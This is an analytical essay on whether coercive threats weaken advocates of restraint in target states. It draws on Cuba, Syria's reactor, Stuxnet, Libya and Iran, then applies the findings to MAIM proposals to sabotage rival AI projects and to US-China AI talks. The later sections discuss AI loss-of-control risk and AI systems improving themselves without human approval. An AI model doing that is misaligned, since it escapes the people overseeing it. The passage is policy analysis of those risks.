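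The Kennedys carefully hid the trade. When Khrushchev confirmed it in a private letter, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back, saying such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his career (National Security Archive, *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, 2022). The president told three of his predecessors that there had been no such deal. The next year, when the missiles left Turkey, the State Department told its embassies to avoid any comparison with Cuba (National Security Archive). Americans who knew about the trade did not admit it publicly until the late 1980s.

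Khrushchev kept the secret too, though revealing it would have helped him. On 30 October he told Czechoslovak leaders that Moscow had "backed down" on Turkey, according to the Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). He claimed victory because Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba, but Chinese and Cuban communists saw the outcome as a surrender.

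Soviet hardliners could use their country's retreat in the Cuban missile crisis because it was public. In *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from his memoir published in Time, Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, says that the military's arguments for a large nuclear build-up prevailed after the crisis. Whenever someone objected, a colleague would ask, "Remember Cuba?" Even Vasily Kuznetsov, a usually calm deputy foreign minister, declared that the country would never again tolerate such humiliation. Shevchenko also says that the generals had wanted a long build-up before the crisis, which then helped them win the argument.

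It is less clear that the Cuban missile crisis led Khrushchev's colleagues to remove him in October 1964. His son Sergei writes in *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall* that the crisis was among the charges. But the journalist Leonid Mlechin, in *Октябрьский (1964 г.) Пленум и судьба страны*, describes a two-hour indictment that focused on agriculture and constant reorganisations, and accused him of little more than haste in foreign affairs. The CIA (1964) could not identify any account of the decisive reasons as clearly authentic.

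Secrecy in 1962 therefore had the opposite effect from the one in Kurizaki's model. It protected the leader who made the threat, while the target had to retreat in public. According to Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, the president hoped that Khrushchev could at least mention the promise about Turkey to his colleagues in the leadership. The promise may well have helped Khrushchev with them, but he could not use it to answer anyone else.

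Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, also suffered for advocating restraint. He had urged Kennedy to consider trading the missiles. In December 1962 The Saturday Evening Post quoted an anonymous official who said that "Adlai wanted a Munich", comparing him to those who had appeased Hitler. According to the National Security Archive's account, the official was Kennedy, who had pencilled the line into a draft to distance himself from the trade. Americans were left to believe that Khrushchev had simply "blinked", which probably made later officials who recommended compromise look weaker than Kennedy.

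### The Syrian reactor

In March 2007 Israeli agents copied photographs from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief. The photographs showed a reactor at Al Kibar, a desert site. Only North Korea had built reactors of that type in recent decades. For *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials about what followed.

President Bush wanted to send an envoy to President Bashar al-Assad with an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under international supervision. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, feared that Assad would stall until the reactor was running, by which point bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. An American official also worried that Assad might put a kindergarten next to the reactor. Even a private threat tells the target what the other side has discovered and gives him time to protect it.

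Israel bombed the reactor without warning shortly after midnight on 6 September and said nothing publicly. Psychologists who had studied Assad had advised the Israeli military that he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by claiming credit. Israeli officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial". Ministers had signed secrecy pledges, a small group in Washington knew about the strike, and Israel had told British intelligence it was coming but not exactly when.

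Few Syrians knew what the building was. The Jerusalem Post reports that the area was closed even to most of Syria's senior commanders. The state news agency announced that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions on empty land. But at least ten workers had died, and perhaps three dozen. A month later, according to VOA, Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building and that retaliation did not have to mean "missile for missile". Within hours, according to Doucet's *Syria-Israel tensions*, Israel admitted striking a military installation, but it did not mention a reactor.

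In April 2008, the United States published its evidence. Assad again denied that the bombed site was nuclear (Reuters, *Syria's President Assad tells newspaper bombed site not nuclear*), and he still did not retaliate. He also defended indirect contacts with Israel and said that direct talks might follow under the next American administration (MEMRI). Because Assad denied that the reactor had ever existed, Syrian hardliners could hardly demand revenge for its destruction. In September 2026, the head of the IAEA said that the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026).

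Israel's silence may explain why Assad did not retaliate, but he might have held back anyway. Syria had not struck back when Israel openly bombed a camp near Damascus in October 2003, and its army was much weaker than Israel's. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA in 2007, had accepted his analysts' view that an American strike would lead to all-out war. He later told Ynet that they had been wrong about Assad.

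Israel immediately claimed credit for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but stayed silent after bombing Syria's reactor in 2007. Saddam Hussein did not retaliate, since he was already at war with Iran, but he then put far more money and scientists into a secret nuclear weapons programme. Syria apparently did not rebuild its reactor. Israel's silence cannot explain all of this difference, because Iraq had much more oil money and Syria relied on North Korean help.

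### Stuxnet before and after its discovery

Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while hiding the fault from the plant's operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges failed in late 2009 or early 2010. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm, with the approval of Bush and then Barack Obama. Neither government has formally acknowledged doing so.

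While Stuxnet stayed secret, nobody in Iran could exploit it politically. According to Sanger, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts or each other, and some lost their jobs. But an attack that the target does not recognise can only delay the nuclear programme, not persuade the government to accept limits on it.

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company discovered the worm, which had spread to computers around the world. By the autumn researchers had worked out its purpose. Iranian officials played it down, much as Assad had done. In late November President Ahmadinejad admitted that enemies had used software to cause problems for a limited number of centrifuges. A week later Iranian negotiators met the six powers in Geneva as planned.

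The security services did find uses for the discovery of Stuxnet. In October 2010 the intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, said that Iran had found Western cyberattacks and arrested several nuclear spies. In 2012 Khamenei set up a council to control internet policy and gave the IRGC's commander a seat on it. Stuxnet was one reason, but he was probably more worried that protesters had organised online in 2009.

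The worm's effect on opinion is hard to separate from that of a more visible attack. On the day Ahmadinejad spoke, bombers on motorcycles killed one nuclear scientist in Tehran, Majid Shahriari, and wounded another, Fereydoon Abbasi. Less than three months later Abbasi, a hardliner with ties to the IRGC, became head of Iran's nuclear agency. The post was open because the previous head had become foreign minister, but surviving an assassination attempt surely did not hurt Abbasi's reputation. Although the bombers did not identify themselves, their attack gave Iran a public funeral and a surviving hero, which the worm's damage to centrifuges could not do.

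Deniability seems to have reduced public anger in Syria, and perhaps in Iran, by letting leaders pretend that little had happened, but this only works if they want to pretend. When Iran's government wanted to denounce an attack, as after the killing of Fakhrizadeh in 2020, it did so even though Israel refused to claim responsibility.

### Silent allies and the seismologists

Advocates of restraint in two rival countries can also help each other. Since popular leaders can win approval for more deals, Putnam expected negotiators to try to strengthen each other's standing at home. But he expected them to find few "silent allies" on the other side on an issue like strategic arms.

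Some American scientists wanted their own government to stop nuclear testing, and some Soviet scientists wanted the same of theirs. *Unarmed Forces* (Matthew Evangelista, 1999) traces how these scientists worked together from the 1950s onwards, often through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met privately to discuss arms control.

His best example comes from the early years of Gorbachev's reforms. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited Washington to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that a ban could not be verified. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main test site. Despite objections from the Soviet military, Velikhov, a physicist who had advised Soviet leaders on Star Wars,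 got the Americans in, and by July they were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the test site.

The project made it harder to claim that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its territory. In August the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests, but dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit. Reagan continued testing. The Soviets resumed their own tests in February 1987, and the Americans had to switch off their instruments during them. The project failed in its immediate aim, but it set a precedent for the on-site inspections in the missile treaty later that year.

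Evangelista argues that the closed Soviet system gave these scientists an unexpected advantage. Outsiders found it hard to reach the leader, but once someone like Velikhov had persuaded him, the leader could overrule the military. As Soviet politics opened up, foreigners could reach more officials, but so could the generals and weapons designers who opposed them. Being public also protected the project, because Velikhov was openly carrying out a policy that Gorbachev had announced, and the instruments gave the Soviet Union something to show the world.

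### The secret channel through Oman

The American and Iranian officials who met in Oman needed secrecy because neither government had announced a policy for them to carry out. In July 2012, Iranian diplomats met two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, in Muscat with Khamenei's wary permission. In March 2013, William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a more senior team. The channel bypassed Saeed Jalili, the hardliner then leading Iran's official nuclear talks.

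The Americans used the secret channel to discuss limited Iranian enrichment, which they were not yet willing to offer publicly. Khamenei could find out whether the offer was serious without admitting that he was bargaining with Washington, and he could have disowned the diplomats if it was not. After Rouhani's election, his own negotiators, including Araghchi, took over the channel. Reporters revealed it on 24 November 2013, hours after the interim agreement, so Iranian advocates of restraint already had a result to defend.

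America's allies were less pleased. Obama told Israel about the talks only at the end of September, and the other powers also learned about them late. In early November the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected to a draft that drew heavily on the talks, which delayed the agreement by two weeks. The secrecy had reduced opposition in Iran but increased it in France and Israel, where it was easier to manage.

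Oman mediated again in 2025, but this time Araghchi's talks with the Americans were public. Mourners at Khamenei's funeral could call Pezeshkian a compromiser partly because his government had sought a deal so openly. A secret channel like the one used in 2013 might not have protected him, since he would still have had to explain two attacks during talks.

### When contacts look like treason

Iranian officials who talk to foreigners have been safest when the Supreme Leader approved the contact. Associates of Mehdi Hashemi, an Iranian radical, leaked the arms-for-hostages deals with the United States to a Lebanese magazine, which revealed them in November 1986. The leak badly embarrassed Reagan but did much less harm to the Iranians involved in the deals. Ayatollah Khomeini, then Supreme Leader, stopped members of parliament from investigating who had dealt with the Americans. Iran executed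 Hashemi by firing squad the next year, officially for other crimes.

That protection does not always outlast a change of government. Hossein Mousavian helped Rouhani negotiate with the Europeans between 2003 and 2005, on the leadership's orders. In 2007, with Ahmadinejad in power, the authorities arrested Mousavian on suspicion of passing information to foreigners. The judiciary later cleared him of spying, but Ahmadinejad kept calling him a spy.

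Even an advocate of restraint who holds office may be unable to protect his staff. Abdolrasoul Dorri-Esfahani, a dual Iranian-Canadian citizen, advised Iran's negotiators on banking for the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2017 a court sentenced him to five years in prison for spying. Rouhani's own intelligence minister said he was innocent, but Rouhani did not control the courts.

Deniable attacks make these accusations easier to believe. Somebody must have told the attackers where the centrifuges were and how they worked, and investigators naturally start with people who meet foreigners. In 2012 Abbasi, by then head of Iran's nuclear agency, told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the IAEA. An Iranian engineer who wanted limits on the programme would have needed to work with the IAEA's inspectors.

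## What separates the cases where pressure backfired from those where it worked

A threat can weaken the people who favour limits on a programme and still slow the programme down, so the table lists these outcomes separately in its last two columns. In the Chinese case, the people who favour limits are the officials and companies that preferred to keep buying American technology.

| Episode | In power beforehand | How public | Assurance | Demand | National symbol? | Advocates of restraint | Programme |
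|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Khrushchev | Public threat, secret trade | Promise not to invade | Remove missiles from Cuba | Little | Lost the argument over arms | Missiles removed, build-up at home |
| Soviet Union, 1981–87 | Ageing party leaders until 1985 | Public | New American missiles would go too | One class of missile | Little | Lost ground in 1983, won after 1985 | Missiles scrapped |
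| Libya, 1986 | Qaddafi | Public air raid | None | In effect, Qaddafi's removal | Some | Little influence | Continued |
| Libya, 2003 | Qaddafi, with pragmatists in office | Mostly private | No attempt to overthrow him | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Little | Won | Dismantled |
| Iran, 2010–13 | Khamenei, hardline president | Public sanctions, secret talks | Sanctions relief | First no enrichment, then limits | Strong | Won the presidency | Grew, then capped |
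| Iran, 2018–21 | Khamenei, pragmatist president | Public | Earlier promise broken | No enrichment, no armed allies | Strong | Lost parliament and presidency | Expanded |
| Iran, sabotage of 2020–21 | The same, with a hardline parliament | Deniable but widely reported | None | None stated | Strong | Overruled, then defended escalation | Delayed, then more advanced |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Khamenei, reformist president | Open war | None believed | No enrichment | Strong | Kept the presidency, lost influence | Plants wrecked, inspections cut |
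| China, since 2018 | Xi, already seeking self-reliance | Public | None | None after ZTE | Growing | Joined the drive for self-reliance | Slower but less dependent |

### Which differences go with success

Four of the nine episodes ended in agreed limits: Cuba, the Soviet missile treaty, Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2013. In all four, the target's leaders had an offer they believed enough to act on, while leaders in the other five had no such offer.

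But the four successful offers also came with demands that the leaders could accept. Washington had stopped trying to remove Qaddafi, and it let Iran keep some enrichment. Smaller demands and more believable promises tend to come together, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered more. *They Will Laugh at Us* tries to separate them for Libya, blaming excessive American demands for the failures before 1998 and weak assurances for those afterwards. It rates the credibility of American threats as high from 1986 onwards, but that of American assurances as low until December 2003. These ratings fit the argument, but their author already knew when Libya gave in, and that may have influenced them.

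Having advocates of restraint in office helped in Libya but was not enough in Iran, where Rouhani was president when the pressure of 2018 began and Pezeshkian was president when the pressure of 2025 began. Khamenei had the final say and enrichment had the same symbolism both times, so neither can explain why pressure helped Rouhani in 2013 and hurt him in 2018. The remaining explanations are the broken promise and the larger American demands. Hoeller (2025), in a history of Iran's programme, also finds that diplomatic incentives sometimes encouraged restraint, while distrust and a sense of "strategic loneliness" pushed Iran to resume and diversify its work.

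Secrecy seems less important. It helped in Libya, but public sanctions preceded the Iranian deal, and NATO deployed its missiles openly. Secrecy is also hard to separate from symbolism, since most Libyans had never heard of the programme and so could not take pride in it. Symbolism may mainly limit what a foreign government can ask for. Iran has accepted caps on enrichment but has never agreed to give it up permanently.

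In Cuba, in China and in Iran after 2025, pressure removed or slowed what the foreign power feared, but advocates of restraint in the target country lost influence. A government that cares only about delay could count all three as successes. But inspections, unlike bombs and embargoes, need the target's consent, which may be harder to get once those advocates have lost influence.

Nine episodes are far too few to settle this. The table compares five features of each episode, which could combine in 32 ways even if each had only two possible values. Four of the nine also come from one country, with the same man in charge for nearly all of that time.

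### Why power makes promises less believable

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, explains why powerful states often fail to get their way. A target considers both whether the other state will punish it for refusing and whether that state will leave it alone if it complies. Military power makes punishment more likely, but it also makes it easier for the stronger state to return with another demand, so power could help or hinder coercion overall. A record of keeping earlier bargains should reduce the target's fear of further demands without weakening the threat.

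An experiment in March 2018 tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. Experts in the scenario explain that this means harassing American forces in the East China Sea.

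The researchers randomly varied two details: whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China, after agreeing in 2020 to divide another island chain with Vietnam, had kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then gave their views as if they were policy advisers. The table shows the average effect of each detail. The two beliefs are measured from 0 to 4, and willingness to resist is measured on a four-step scale.

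| Average change | China stronger | China kept its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that China would act if refused | +0.40 | No effect |
| Belief that China would stop if satisfied | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand | −0.18 | −0.29 |

China's power made its promise less believable, but it strengthened the threat by about twice as much, so on balance it made people more willing to give in. China keeping its deal with Vietnam made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. These effects are modest. The 0.34-point gain in the belief that China would stop is only a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

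The effect of greater power may also depend on how believable the threat already is. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so stronger forces could still make it more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that if a target already believes the threat, additional power may mostly make the accompanying promise of restraint less believable. This seems to fit Iran, whose leaders had little reason to doubt American air power.

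The respondents were ordinary Americans with nothing at stake. The researchers argue that real officials, who are more used to thinking several moves ahead, should worry about future demands at least as much as the respondents did, but they did not test this. They also did not measure how respondents would judge a colleague who recommended compliance. The experiment does suggest why that colleague would struggle to persuade the others. He has to predict that the foreign power will stop at its present demand, and they may find this harder to believe when that power is stronger.

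*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the book that contains *They Will Laugh at Us*, calls this trade-off the "assurance dilemma" and gives three reasons why targets expect punishment even if they comply. The foreign power may have other demands, other states or politicians could punish the target independently, and a concession may reveal secrets that invite new threats. South Africa refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it also faced sanctions over apartheid and expected them to continue whatever it did about its nuclear programme. Iraq destroyed its weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War but came to believe that nothing would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

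The book also argues that Iran began serious negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli strike had receded, which counts against the idea that fear produced the deal. But it reports that in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work although nobody had offered it any assurance. The concession was partial, and Iran moved some of the work underground or into forms it could more easily deny. A severe enough threat can apparently win a concession without an assurance, though perhaps not a settlement that inspectors can check.

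Governments seem to give assurances much less thought than threats. In the American National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, threats outnumber assurances by thirteen to one. After the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, wrote that Trump's threats were severe enough and that his problem was getting Iran to believe his assurances.

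### How often threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41 percent. *When Do Threats Work?* cites lower estimates of 18, 29 and 31 percent for American threats, and *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Pauly and Weiss) gives 35 percent for such demands in general. Much of the variation probably comes from which threats scholars include and how much compliance they count as success.

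Threats from stronger states succeeded less often. States that spent more on their military than the target succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those that spent less. States with nuclear weapons got full compliance from only 6 of the 33 targets that had none (18 percent), compared with 46 percent in all other cases. Yet threats accompanied by a show of force, such as mobilising troops, worked half the time, while those without one worked in only 6 of 48 cases. These comparisons do not account for other differences between the disputes.

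One explanation is that strong states demand more. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 100 to each side, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and State A would lose 10 from the fighting whether or not it won. A determined target, which would also lose 10 from the fighting, will give up as much as 60 to avoid war. A less determined one, which would lose 20, will give up as much as 70. State A can safely demand 60, or it can demand 70 and risk a war that is worth only 40 to it on average. Demanding 70 is better for State A on average if the chance that the target is determined is below 33 percent.

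If A's forces improve so that A loses only 5 from a war and either target loses twice as much as before, the safe demand rises to 70 and the risky one to 90. A now does better on average with the risky demand as long as the chance of meeting a determined target is below 44 percent. A will therefore make the risky demand, and fail, in some disputes where it used to make the safe one.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a weak state may resist a strong one to build a reputation that deters later demands. Cebul and colleagues think the target may expect more demands whatever it does. *Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that some demands by great powers are so severe that conceding them would endanger a weak state's survival.

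However, Sechser's data do not record whether hardliners gained or lost influence in the target state. A state can comply while its hardliners grow stronger, as happened in the Soviet Union in 1962.

### Sanctions and the leaders they target

Research on economic sanctions bears more directly on domestic politics. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), which funds research on violence, reports that sanctions succeed about 30 percent of the time and that the governments they target typically become more repressive. *Economic sanctions and political stability and violence in target countries*, a review of the literature, finds substantial evidence of this increase in repression, and Wood (2008), in *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation*, found the same pattern between 1976 and 2001. More repression hurts advocates of restraint who depend on elections or open debate, but it may matter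 less to those who work inside the government, as Libya's pragmatists did.

Scholars disagree about whether sanctions bring leaders down. *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (Marinov 2005) compared many countries over time and found that they do. But *Hazards or Hassles* (2015) points out that leaders who attract sanctions may already have been more or less likely than others to lose power. After allowing for this, it found a much smaller effect and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets.

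The literature review suggests that the outcome depends on the type of government. Sanctions tend to endanger elected leaders but have no clear effect on autocrats, except where one man rules through personal loyalty rather than a party or an army. Unlike China's Communist Party, Qaddafi probably fits that exception. Even where a leader falls, his successor may be more hostile to limits.

### Threats that leave nothing to study

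All these figures cover only threats that were stated and recorded. If a government never starts a nuclear programme because it expects an attack, there is no crisis to record. Sechser acknowledges that some of the most important threats, those that deter invasion, work without being stated. He left out threats meant to prevent a new action, and he thinks unstated demands matter less in his data because it is hard to hint at a specific concession. Failed threats are easier to see because they end in sanctions, sabotage or war, so the known cases probably make threats look less effective than they are.

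A different bias makes threats seem to produce more hardliners than they do. Suppose a country has twenty rivals, and hardliners govern ten of them. It threatens eight of those ten, because they are building weapons, and only two of the other ten. Hardliners then govern 80 percent of the threatened states and 20 percent of the rest, even if the threats changed nothing. When *Hazards or Hassles* corrected for this kind of bias, the apparent effect of sanctions shrank.

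States also adjust their demands to the target. Sechser argues that they ask for less when they expect determined resistance, so threats may succeed more often against determined opponents than against weak-willed ones. A scholar who saw a determined opponent comply might wrongly conclude that its hardliners had lost.

Comparing the same country at different times, as with Iran in 2013 and 2018, avoids part of the difficulty. But foreign governments choose when to apply pressure as well as where, and Rouhani was already losing support when Trump left the nuclear deal.

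## What threats to sabotage AI projects could do inside China and the United States

Neither Washington nor Beijing has officially threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, so predictions about the effects of such a threat have to draw on nuclear and trade disputes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the most detailed plan for such threats, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that governments would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance anyway, and that they should make this danger explicit to deter such bids.

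### How MAIM is supposed to produce restraint

The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works a hundred times faster than a person. Even if progress were only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. A rival government would have reason for alarm because the developer might acquire weapons that nobody could resist if it kept control of the AI, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Ordinary AI services are not supposed to be targets.

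The response would escalate from espionage to covert interference, then to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary. They want governments to know these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

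A government that expects sabotage has a reason to show that its AI projects are harmless. It might admit inspectors, or let an AI system examine a project's code and report only whether the project follows the rules. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that governments will eventually allow a slow recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, under international supervision and share the benefits.

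### The critics and the reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answered several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. David Abecassis had warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but they said most projections put it at months or years.

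Among other critics, Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that governments cannot easily observe each other's progress, and Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND feared that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that inspections and agreed steps would reduce them.

Rehman's group also objected that a country loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. An official who recommends compliance therefore has little to offer his colleagues. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival, because it would push the rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend on protection instead of research. They may be right about the spending, but much of that money would go to security services and others who gain from a lasting threat.

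None of the objections that Hendrycks and Khoja answer is about a backlash inside the threatened country. Their only comment on domestic opinion is that governments should have little difficulty justifying sabotage to their own people. The original paper's chapter on deterrence mostly treats each state as a single rational actor. Neither MAIM's supporters nor these critics have made predictions about factions in Beijing or Washington, so any such prediction has to be inferred from other disputes.

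Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote this three months after the strikes of June 2025. By then, Iran's parliament had voted to suspend cooperation with inspectors. This makes Iran an awkward precedent for MAIM, which is supposed to end with more inspections.

### Who wants limits in China

Some Chinese scientists asked for a limit on self-improving AI before anyone proposed MAIM. In Beijing in March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, joined Western researchers in a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. If the United States threatened to sabotage projects to build self-improving AI, it would be demanding roughly the same limit.

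Chinese officials have also called for AI safety. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, said of AI at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Xi called for AI to remain under human control when he met Trump in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The Chinese leadership treats AI safety and self-reliance as compatible. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response. He also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. Institutions that gained from the chip controls, such as Huawei and the Cyberspace Administration, can cite the speech in support of self-reliance, while Yao can cite it in support of safety. Outsiders can't tell who would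 win if a safety rule slowed down China's best models.

Some Chinese security officials may also support restraint in AI development. The Communist Party insists on controlling companies, newspapers and the army, so it has good reason to fear software it cannot control. After an American threat, a security official who argued for restraint on these grounds would probably attract less suspicion than a scientist with foreign friends.

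### Who wants limits in the United States

Many of the most prominent American advocates of restraint build AI themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

In September the head of Anthropic, one of those companies, made his own appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), saying that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks, including loss of control, could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement,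 which is close to what MAIM treats as grounds for sabotage.

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to keep the export controls on China while cooperating with Beijing on safety. His company, Anthropic, takes the same view and argues that democracies must lead in AI.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to go much further. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter, so he expects that the United States will need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious.

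The best-known opponent is David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar". Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that he warned in June that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead of six to nine months over China. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, also reports that he prefers product liability to government approval of new models.

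Some people who favour regulation also distrust the companies. Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. American advocates of restraint are therefore already divided over China and over the companies, without any foreign threat.

### What the Trump-Xi talks have produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough but cited analysts who thought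 the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected China and the United States to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covered the speech, also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails. After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

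These steps are small, but they allow officials in both capitals to discuss AI safety with each other. The talks can also survive some pressure. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Xi still met Trump at the airport, an honour he had given no other foreign leader since taking power.

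The incident channel looks more vulnerable to a sabotage threat than the summits do. If a Chinese laboratory briefly lost control of a system that had started to improve itself, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington. But if Washington had promised to disable any such project, the warning would reveal that China had one, and the official who wanted to send it would have to explain why it would not invite an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what would happen after an alert, so Chinese officials would have little reassurance.

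A threat could also make it harder for Beijing to tell friendly American officials from hostile ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Chinese officials blamed the latest chip controls partly on divisions within Trump's administration. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), she advised Xi's team to negotiate "night and day" with the administration's friendlier members, whom Putnam would have called silent allies. If the whole administration endorsed a sabotage doctrine, Chinese officials would have more trouble believing that it had any friendly members.

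### Where AI differs from a nuclear programme

Private companies own most of the leading AI projects, whereas governments owned the nuclear programmes in Iran and Libya. The companies' customers and investors would dislike an attack, so the companies might press their government to accept limits, as Libya's oil managers did. They might instead ask the government for protection. That would bring security officers into the laboratories, and employees who need a security clearance cannot sign open letters as freely as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did.

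A backlash would also have much less time to fade. Soviet advocates of restraint lost ground in 1983 and had recovered by 1987, and Iranian reformists won the presidency again six years after the United States left the nuclear deal. If a recursion takes months or a few years, a backlash as long as those could last through the whole period when limits would matter most. On the other hand, hardliners would have less time to build budgets and careers around the threat.

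AI is also useful to far more people than enriched uranium is. Hospitals, shops and schools may depend on the same data centres that train new models, so a threat against one laboratory could sound like a threat to everyone. That would help hardliners present the programme as a national cause. But this shared dependence also means sabotage would do more damage to the target country, and its government could keep most of the civilian benefits while giving up only unsupervised self-improvement. Iran never had such a good option, because even modest limits on enrichment restricted what it called a national right.

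The difference that most favours advocates of restraint is that they can fear losing control of AI whatever other countries do. Rouhani lost his main argument for nuclear limits when sanctions returned, but Yao's argument would still hold if the United States withdrew its threat or broke a promise. This fear also lets Chinese leaders present a limit on AI as their own decision.

It is less certain whether officials would still listen. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that rivalry could lead governments to accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. A threat that makes the rivalry feel more dangerous could therefore leave officials less receptive even to an argument that does not depend on the rivalry.

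### The case that a threat would help

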